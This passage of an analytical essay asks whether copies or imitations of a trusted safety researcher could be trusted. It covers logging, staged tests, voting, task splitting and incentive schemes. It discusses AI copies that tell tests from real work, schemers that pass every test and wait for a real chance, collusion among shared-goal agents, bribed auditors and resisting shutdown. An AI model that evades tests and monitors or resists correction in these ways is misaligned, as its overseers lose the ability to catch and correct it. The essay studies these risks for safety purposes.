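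The copy is supposed to keep the original's conscience, since conscience is part of character and not an outside check. Given the same input, the copy will have the same qualms as the original. But it will also have excuses that the original never had. It can tell itself that the files in front of it may not be real, that some other copy will catch the mistake, or that whoever switched it on is to blame. When Milgram's volunteers asked who was responsible for the man receiving the shocks, the experimenter said that he himself was, and many of them continued.

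### When the copy knows what it is

Several of these checks work only on a copy that thinks they apply to it. If the copy believes it is the employed original, with a salary, a manager and a mortgage, it may behave as if someone were watching even when nobody has looked at its work for months. A copy that knows its real situation has received a different input from the original and may behave quite differently.

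Doubt falls somewhere in between. If the copy thinks there is a probability $q$ that the usual checks apply, the rule becomes $g > k + q\pi L$. The researcher with £2,000 of conscience and £10,000 of caution refuses offers of up to £12,000 while she is sure of being an ordinary employee. A copy of her that thinks the chances are even refuses offers of up to £7,000, and a copy that knows nobody will ever check refuses only the first £2,000. (This assumes that it still has some use for the money.)

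Behavioural imitations may be less sensitive to the loss of outside checks. Recorded work is mostly work that somebody could have looked at, so an imitation trained on records learns how the person behaves when observed. If an input mentions that nobody will read the answer, the imitation has few examples to go on and may continue to behave as the person does when observed. It would then be more honest than the person, but only because it copied them inaccurately. This effect is unreliable, since the imitation might equally fill the gap with what people in general, or characters in novels, do when no one is looking.

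It seems wiser for a deployer to set up real checks and tell an emulation about them than to hide from it that it is an emulation. Hiding this could work for a task that takes an hour. For longer tasks, the company would have to fake emails from friends, a body, a weekend and many other things, and an AI safety researcher chosen for being careful with evidence would be among the first to suspect. When the copy found out, it would immediately lose its fear of the imaginary checks. It would also learn that its employer had been lying to it, which would probably lower $k$.

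### Checks that a copy could gain

Some checks would be much easier to apply to a copy than to a person. The simplest is a complete log. No employer can record everything a researcher reads, writes and says, but a computer can store all of a copy's inputs and outputs without extra effort. Reading the log would be harder, because a copy running a hundred times faster than a person would produce more than three months of work a day. Other machines would have to do most of the reading. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from several vendors check one another's outputs, much as colleagues might notice that someone is behaving strangely.

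Repeated testing could do more. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010) discusses how the owners of brain emulations might establish the emulations' loyalties. They could put an emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, examine its software directly, and then make working copies of a version that passed. Martin and Mercer make a related point about language models, which keep answering however long they are tested. With enough computing power, testers might be able to evaluate one in a day, far less time than it takes to judge a person's trustworthiness.

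Exact copying would get around one of the obstacles to testing people. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts, which would occupy a living person for 700 hours. A company could make 3,000 copies from the same saved state and test them all at the same time in 14 minutes, without involving the original. None of the copies would know about the others.

Restarting a copy makes such tests possible and is also a check in itself. If a copy begins to behave oddly, its owner can go back to a version from before the trouble started. Investigators could also replay the day with one email removed to see whether that email caused the change. But restarting ends the continuing relationships on which reputation depends, so a deployer who relies heavily on restarts gives up reputation as a check.

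Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy run by emulations, describes how a short-lived copy could look through confidential material, report a brief verdict and then end, so that nothing else it learned gets out. This has no human equivalent, and it would let an outside inspector audit secret work without becoming a security risk. Someone would still have to trust the verdict, and a copy that knows it will soon end has little to fear from giving a false one.

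Inspecting a copy's internals is the most attractive of these checks and the furthest from working. The owner of an emulation would have a complete record of its simulated brain, but neuroscientists are nowhere near being able to read intentions from such a record. Cruder signs, such as unusual stress while writing a routine memo, might be detectable sooner, though they would produce false alarms because honest people get stressed too.

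Any of these checks could affect the copy's attitude to its work. The original agreed to an ordinary job with ordinary supervision. A copy that learns that its employer records its every thought, and has already run it through 3,000 staged betrayals, might respond like the players in Falk and Kosfeld's game who were required to give a minimum amount. The extra supervision raises $\pi$ but may lower $k$ in every copy that finds out about it.

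People also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. American hospitals receive unannounced visits from accreditation inspectors, who usually stay for most of a week. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during those weeks with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the weeks before and after. The share who died within 30 days was 7.03% for those admitted during inspections and 7.21% for the others. The difference is small, but the doctors and nurses presumably wanted to save lives whether or not inspectors were there.

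Tests therefore measure a copy's ordinary behaviour only if it can't tell them from ordinary work. If nine out of ten opportunities to do harm are staged and look exactly like the real ones, any copy that would ever give in has a 90% chance of first doing so in a test, where it hurts nobody. The copy's own estimate of $\pi$ should also be at least 90%, far more than any tax authority can achieve. Martin and Mercer recommend keeping such tests private so that nobody can prepare for them.

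Tests are a weak check if a copy can sometimes confirm that it isn't in one, perhaps because it can see the effects of its actions on the outside world. A copy inclined to cheat only when it's safe will then pass every test and wait for a real opportunity. Byrnes likewise argues that an AI that fears getting caught, but has no kindness or pride behind the fear, will hold back until it has a really good plan.

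If the original isn't a schemer, a company could run a more informative experiment. It would give half of the copies a task and truthfully tell them that an auditor will read everything, then give the other half the same task with evidence meant to convince them that nobody will. The difference between their failure rates would show how much this person's honesty depends on that check, which no record of supervised work can reveal. The experiment would work only if the second group believed the evidence, even though the company would in fact be watching them.

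## Can copies be made more trustworthy than the person, and do they need to be?

On any given input, an exact copy is as likely to do harm as the original, so a developer who wants something safer has to change either the copy or its surroundings. The equivalence argument holds only if every response keeps its original probability, so it no longer applies once the developer alters the copy to remove a weakness. The developer then needs separate evidence that the change removed the weakness and did nothing else.

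How serious this dilemma is depends on what we know about the change. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, asks how fast the guarantee disappears as an imitation becomes less exact. If we knew that a copy behaved just like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points, he thinks we could still be fairly sure that it wouldn't hide anything nasty in its work. If we knew only that its outputs were numerically close to Christiano's, he would expect a clever adversary to exploit the small differences. And if we knew only that people couldn't tell the copy from a human, we would have no protection against harm that people can't detect. His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. We can easily test that the program solves the puzzle, but testing that it does nothing else is much harder.

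An improvement is therefore safest when it resembles the lost IQ points, a single change whose effects we understand.

### Choosing the person's best moments

The mildest way to improve a copy is to choose when to make it. An emulation saved on a good morning is still an exact copy, so the equivalence argument fully applies, but the emulation keeps all the person's blind spots.

In 2018, the researcher Wei Dai suggested going further by idealising the person's surroundings without changing the person. He imagined an emulation living with other people in a familiar, supportive virtual environment that powerful manipulators couldn't reach. One commenter objected that he would rather trust real people facing a situation than idealised people thinking about it in comfort. Christiano answered that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement.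 He also mentioned Vladimir Slepnev's worry that they might conclude they were living in a simulation and therefore behave differently.

With a behavioural imitation, the obvious method is to delete the person's lapses from the training records. If a fraction $r$ of the recorded responses are harmful, and a reviewer finds and deletes a share $d$ of those without deleting anything else, a faithful imitation of what remains has a failure rate of

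$$r' = \frac{r(1-d)}{1-rd}.$$

With $r$ at 1% and $d$ at 80%, cleaning the records cuts the failure rate to about 0.2%. But if the same reviewer later checks the imitation's work, they will miss all the remaining failures, because these are of a kind they can't see. Harm then gets through on about 0.2% of tasks. If the developer had left the records alone, the reviewer would have caught 80% of the failures in the imitation's work, and harm would also have got through on 0.2% of tasks. Cleaning the records helps only if the people who do it can spot things that the people checking the finished work would miss, or if nobody is going to check the finished work.

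Deleting bad examples also doesn't show the imitation what to do instead. Suppose a researcher always approves her best friend's experiments, however dangerous. A reviewer can delete all the bad approvals, but there will still be no example of her refusing her friend. The imitation then has to extrapolate from how she treats other people. It may do this well, but it is no longer imitating her, because she would have approved the experiments.

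An emulation has no training records to clean, so removing a weakness would mean editing the simulated brain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers which human drives to leave out of a brain-like AI. He would omit the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. The other drives are harder to separate. He thinks sympathy on its own would produce a ruthless maximiser of pleasure, which might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. In people, the desire for approval restrains sympathy by leading them to take pride in respecting what others want. An engineer who removed a researcher's desire for approval because it made her easy to flatter might also remove that restraint. The dilemma is worst for emulations because nobody could say in advance what else the edit would change.

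### Outvoting the lapses

Reliability amplification leaves each copy as it is and changes only how their answers are combined. If three copies each fail on some input with probability $r$, through separate lapses, then a majority fails with probability

$$3r^2 - 2r^3.$$

If the original fails 1 time in 1,000, a group of copies that decides by vote fails about 1 time in 333,000. The group doesn't exactly imitate anyone, but we can calculate its failure rate from the original's, so most of the guarantee still holds. The calculation doesn't help with inputs that the person usually gets wrong, because voting makes errors on those more likely.

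Voting among copies also assumes that their answers are easy to compare. Three copies can vote on whether to release a file, but three research plans will never match word for word, so something has to decide which plans agree. If another copy decides, a lapse by that copy can invalidate the vote.

Christiano had a subtler worry, that a group of corrigible agents may not be corrigible as a group. He calls an agent corrigible if it is honest and cooperative with the people it works for and helps them notice and correct mistakes. One copy might ask what the user wants and get back a description of the user's values. Another might then ask which behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions are harmless, but the group is now pursuing a fixed set of goals when it was supposed to be taking instructions. Outvoting wouldn't prevent this, because no copy has made a mistake that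 the others would recognise. Christiano concluded that the person would need to be sensible and also understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous.

### Breaking up dangerous messages

Voting is also useless against an argument that would persuade every copy. Christiano's proposal for security amplification would prevent any copy from seeing the whole argument. In the version he called meta-execution, each copy looks at one small piece of the input and answers other copies' questions about it. In his example, the phrase "not playing solitaire" would ruin the agent. One copy might see only that some [x] lacks a property [z], while others would know what [x] and [z] stand for. The group could then work out what the phrase implies without any one copy reading all of it.

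To say when this should work, Christiano needed a measure of how complex a question is. Imagine asking the person to pick a question at random, using any method that isn't deliberately malicious. They might type a random string of letters or think of something from their own life. Half the time, they choose a smaller question that would come up while answering some other random question. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that they end up with question $Q$, its complexity is

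$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,000 draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. A short message can still be very complex in this sense if hardly anyone would think of it.

Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest message that makes the person misbehave, and let $k_0$ be the level at which questions are too simple to split any further. Christiano's condition is that

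$$k_A > k_0.$$

If this holds, the group can break any message complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a single copy. A group of such groups should be even harder to attack.

The pieces have to be simpler than the original question, and splitting a question doesn't guarantee that. Christiano's example of a simple piece is "When did [a] happen?" It could come up while deciding whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or in many other inquiries, so it is more probable than any of them. If each question splits into $N$ pieces, a piece is simpler than the question it came from when that question accounts for less than $1/(2N)$ of the total probability of all the questions that could have produced the piece. With 16 pieces,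 the limit is 1/32, so each piece has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

Christiano also considered how to check that simple questions are safe. One person writing a random question every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people could produce two million. He suspected that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by writing random questions, so he concluded that developers could test the equivalent of 100 million random questions (about 27 bits). He guessed that none of these would contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed researcher. He would feel fairly unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$ questions (about 100 bits), and didn't know where in between the attacks would begin.

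This test would suit an exact copy well. At 30 seconds each, 100 million questions would take one person 95 years without sleep, but a thousand copies running a hundred times faster than a person could answer them in about eight hours. A thief who ran the same random search on a stolen copy at the same rate for a year would get through about 100 billion questions, 1,000 times as many, which adds only 10 bits. An intelligent search would go further, but nobody knows how much.

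This security means that the group loses some of the person's abilities. No member is allowed to read a whole French sentence, so the group's translations get worse. After enough rounds of splitting, it may know no French and can only recommend consulting a dictionary. Christiano was prepared to accept such losses because the group could learn to use outside expertise, but he didn't know whether a large enough group of these restricted workers could still solve hard problems.

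Each answer would still come from an exact copy of the trusted person, but people trusted her because of how she handles whole problems. Her good judgement about a research programme is weak evidence of how well a thousand copies of her would do if each saw six words. The equivalence argument applies to each copy's answer but gives little reason to trust the combined result. In a note added to his 2016 proposal, Christiano wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution on its own clearly can't work.

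### What happened when people tried splitting tasks

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested a related idea with human volunteers. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. In both cases the expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The researchers accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely.

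The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it classified 69% of the claims correctly. The researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results, though. Other rules they tried got between 55% and 67% right, because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

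Better judges couldn't easily have avoided some of the method's mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats," which sound like descriptions of teenagers. The rest of the review made it fairly clear that the activists were adults (one had graduated from college), but no short quotation showed this, so the second expert had no good way to rebut the claim. Copies of one excellent judge would disagree with one another less than Ought's volunteers did, but they still couldn't use a fact that was missing from the piece they were given.

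At its best settings, the method also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. A safety team that worked like this would be hard to fool mainly because it rejected most proposals, including good ones. Ought expected larger arguments and better instructions to help. But a reader later asked, in a comment on Owain Evans's announcement of the results, what had become of the work and what that implied for alignment plans that depend on splitting tasks.

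John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that such plans can work in general. He agrees that people split up some problems very successfully, as on assembly lines and in competitive markets. But a plan for solving alignment this way would have to split every part of the problem, and one part that people can't split could ruin it. A group of 100 can in principle do anything an individual can, by letting one member do the whole job (though he thinks groups often fail to think of this). If one copy did the whole job, it would have to read everything and would lose the protection against dangerous messages. Wentworth also expects groups of human imitations to have much the same problems as human institutions, because their members behave like humans.

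Yudkowsky objects that if good people each carry out a few steps of a computer program by hand, their goodness has no effect on the program, because none of them can see what it is for. He imagines a group whose members each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and reaching algebra by the evening. If such a group invented an advanced technique for training neural networks, no member would understand it, so none could tell whether the group was using it for good or evil.

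Christiano replied that a system turns bad because of particular optimisation pressures inside it, and that he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. He hoped to start with weak agents that had none of these pressures and combine them without introducing any. He accepted that the plan would fail if this proved impossible, and wanted to find out by experimenting on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky's objection seems to me stronger than this reply for copies of a conscientious person. Such a person refuses to help with sabotage when she recognises it. Giving her only a tiny piece of a task makes her harder to manipulate but, for the same reason, less able to notice what she is helping with.

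### Copying several people

A developer could also copy more than one person. Clymer worries that in a population of identical agents, a single idea, perhaps a bit of philosophy, could spread and change every agent's values, when a human overseer might have noticed and stepped in. One of his conditions for handing work to AI agents is therefore that their failures be no more correlated with one another than with those of the people they replace.

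As with the two-person rule, copies of different people are far less likely than copies of one person to betray their employer together. But they are more likely to include at least one betrayer, so the developer has to make sure that no single copy can do much damage.

Copying several different people preserves more of the original argument than the other improvements do. Every worker is still an exact copy of somebody, and only the claim that the originals fail independently needs new evidence. Developers can look for it by checking whether the living people make the same mistakes and respond to the same arguments. The main limit is the supply of suitable people. Yudkowsky thought that finding even 100 who were trustworthy enough would be a lot to ask. A developer who needs more people will have to accept weaker candidates, or several from the same small profession with the same favourite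 theories.

### Is human level enough?

Making copies more trustworthy than the person would not be urgent if an ordinary trustworthy person were good enough. Even Yudkowsky called Christiano reasonably aligned and was willing to let someone give him "the keys to the universe," expecting him to hand them back later.

Clymer argues for a human-level standard by asking whether a company would be safer with AI agents doing a task or with people still overseeing it. He leaves aside how large the remaining risk is. Human overseers can leak secrets, tamper with training data, collude with a misbehaving AI or make honest mistakes, so keeping them isn't necessarily safer. He would hand over a task if the agents were both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replaced. He doesn't think the agents would have to be saintly to be more trustworthy, because people at work want their colleagues'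 approval as well as to do the job well.

An exact copy of a person would have the same character as that person. But Clymer calls an agent trustworthy if it is about as safe as it appears to be in tests, and in this sense a copy could be more trustworthy than the original. After thousands of tests, a company would know much more about how safely the copy behaves than it knows about the person.

Clymer also thinks AI agents should face stricter tests than people, because we have far more experience with people. He suggests that researchers work with the agents for several months while others try hard to make them misbehave. He would also remove a year of safety research from the agents' training data and see whether they could rediscover its results. The company would hold the agents to the same standard of conduct as human employees, but would demand more proof that they meet it. For a supposedly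 exact copy of a person, much of that proof would have to show that the copy matches the original.

He would also like AI agents to have some of the incentives that keep people honest. His test case is an AI that offers its human auditor a share of whatever power it later gains. He expects most people to report the offer because they have comfortable lives to lose, would be fired and embarrassed if caught accepting it, and couldn't be sure the AI would keep its promise. To give AI agents similar reasons, he suggests promising them a share of the benefits of AI, paying them in a digital currency for catching one another's misconduct, and keeping records so that wiser systems can reward them later. He considers these incentives weaker protection than good motives or good controls.

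These incentives work only if the agents want different things. If they all want the same outcome, none of them gains by reporting a colleague who is trying to bring it about. A thousand copies of one researcher would share her convictions about how the world should handle AI. A bonus might persuade one copy to report another that was stealing for itself, but it would be much less likely to do so if the other was breaking the rules for a cause they both believed in.

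### Situations that nobody has faced

Wei Dai has argued that AI designers shouldn't start by assuming that people are safe. People learned their instincts in a narrow range of circumstances, and powerful technology will take them far outside it. He imagines someone discovering that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. That person would have to decide whether they may switch the game off, whether it helps to save it first if they never intend to restart it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Refusing to switch anything off isn't safe either, because it could waste an enormous amount of resources that might do more good elsewhere.

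A commenter took the opposite view, that gut feelings are the safety check and reflection is what goes wrong. Someone with a grand theory may conclude that society has to kill a whole class of people to reach a golden age, and only the feeling that killing so many people is wrong may stop them. Dai accepted that reflection often goes wrong and suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other. An exact copy would inherit both, in the same balance as the original. But it may face questions about copies and simulated minds every day, and the original had no practice judging those by instinct.

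Most people have also never had much power. A critic of a scheme similar to Christiano's pointed out that someone who wouldn't do a certain thing now might do it if they had a trillion dollars.

Byrnes argues that if people can reach a good future, AIs that are similar enough to people probably can too, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject human-like AI because people have faults, since the alternative is usually to leave the same people in charge.

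But the reply is about humanity, and a developer would copy one person, or at most a few. If people do reach a good future, it may be because billions of them disagree, vote one another out of office and have decades to correct their mistakes. A thousand copies of one researcher, thinking a hundred times faster than everyone else, would have her good intentions without those advantages. Byrnes himself warns that human drives might lead to different behaviour in a mind that didn't grow up in a human body and culture, at human speed. An emulation of an adult would have had that upbringing but would no longer live under those conditions.

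### Do safe motives have to be human ones?

If human motives are neither perfect nor well tested in new situations, perhaps developers should aim for something else. Carlsmith (2025) discusses this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replying to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over the world and create a future people would find worthless.

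Carlsmith thinks it would be enough to build AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power. He thinks this leaves more room for error than building AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can, where he accepts that slightly wrong values could be disastrous. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty," which matches honesty in every test but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI is still safe if the two also match in the dangerous situations it meets. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases and both be reliable in practice.

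Carlsmith compares this to recognising pictures of cats. An image classifier can get nearly all ordinary pictures right even if its concept of a cat is peculiar. But if it were used to produce the most catlike image possible, the result might be very strange. He thinks turning down bad actions is more like recognising cats, while shaping the whole future according to one's values is more like producing the most catlike image.

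He still worries about strange motives, because they make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems that have them. An exact copy would be easier to predict, because people have a lifetime of experience predicting other people, and the copy's friends could predict it even better.

Even so, perfectly human motives wouldn't give Carlsmith everything he wants. He considers an AI rogue if it resists shutdown or changes to its values, but he points out that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, and an exact copy would presumably feel the same way. He also explains that an AI that cares about long-term outcomes has more reason to seek power, unless it objects strongly enough to the methods. A researcher whom a company chose for her devotion to humanity's future would care about long-term outcomes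 more than almost anyone, so her objections to seizing power would have to be very strong. A quiet career in a laboratory has probably never tested them.

### The person alone and the person at work

Whether human-level trustworthiness is enough also depends on whether we mean a person alone or a person surrounded by colleagues, auditors and laws. The researcher in the earlier example does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and her organisation's checks stop 95% of those failures. The table compares her with various arrangements of copies.

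| Arrangement | Tasks on which harm gets through |
|---|---|
| The researcher or one exact copy, no outside checks | 1 in 1,000 |
| The researcher or one exact copy, with the checks | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three copies voting, no outside checks, only random lapses | 1 in 333,000 |
| Three copies voting, no outside checks, a fifth of failures from blind spots | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same three copies, with the checks | 1 in 100,000 |

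If all her failures are random lapses, three copies that check one another are safer than she was at work, even if nobody else checks them. If a fifth of her failures come from blind spots, the three copies are five times safer than she is alone but four times as dangerous as she is inside her organisation, so they could truthfully be called either better or worse than human. To match her record at work, they would need outside checks that stop about three quarters of their remaining failures. No copy of her can see those failures, so people who think differently from her would have to do the checking.

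Clymer assumes that the organisation stays unchanged, and in that case a copy as good as the person is good enough to replace her. But a company that has just saved a thousand salaries may be tempted to cut its auditors too, and it would then be comparing its copies with the wrong row of the table.

The amount of work also matters. If the researcher does 1,000 tasks a year inside her organisation, harm gets through about once every 20 years. If a thousand copies each do as much, with checks that are just as good, harm gets through about 50 times a year. That is acceptable if the harms are small, since the company is getting a thousand times as much done. But if 1 in 10,000 of these harms is a catastrophe, the researcher would cause one about every 200,000 years and her copies would cause one about every 200 years.
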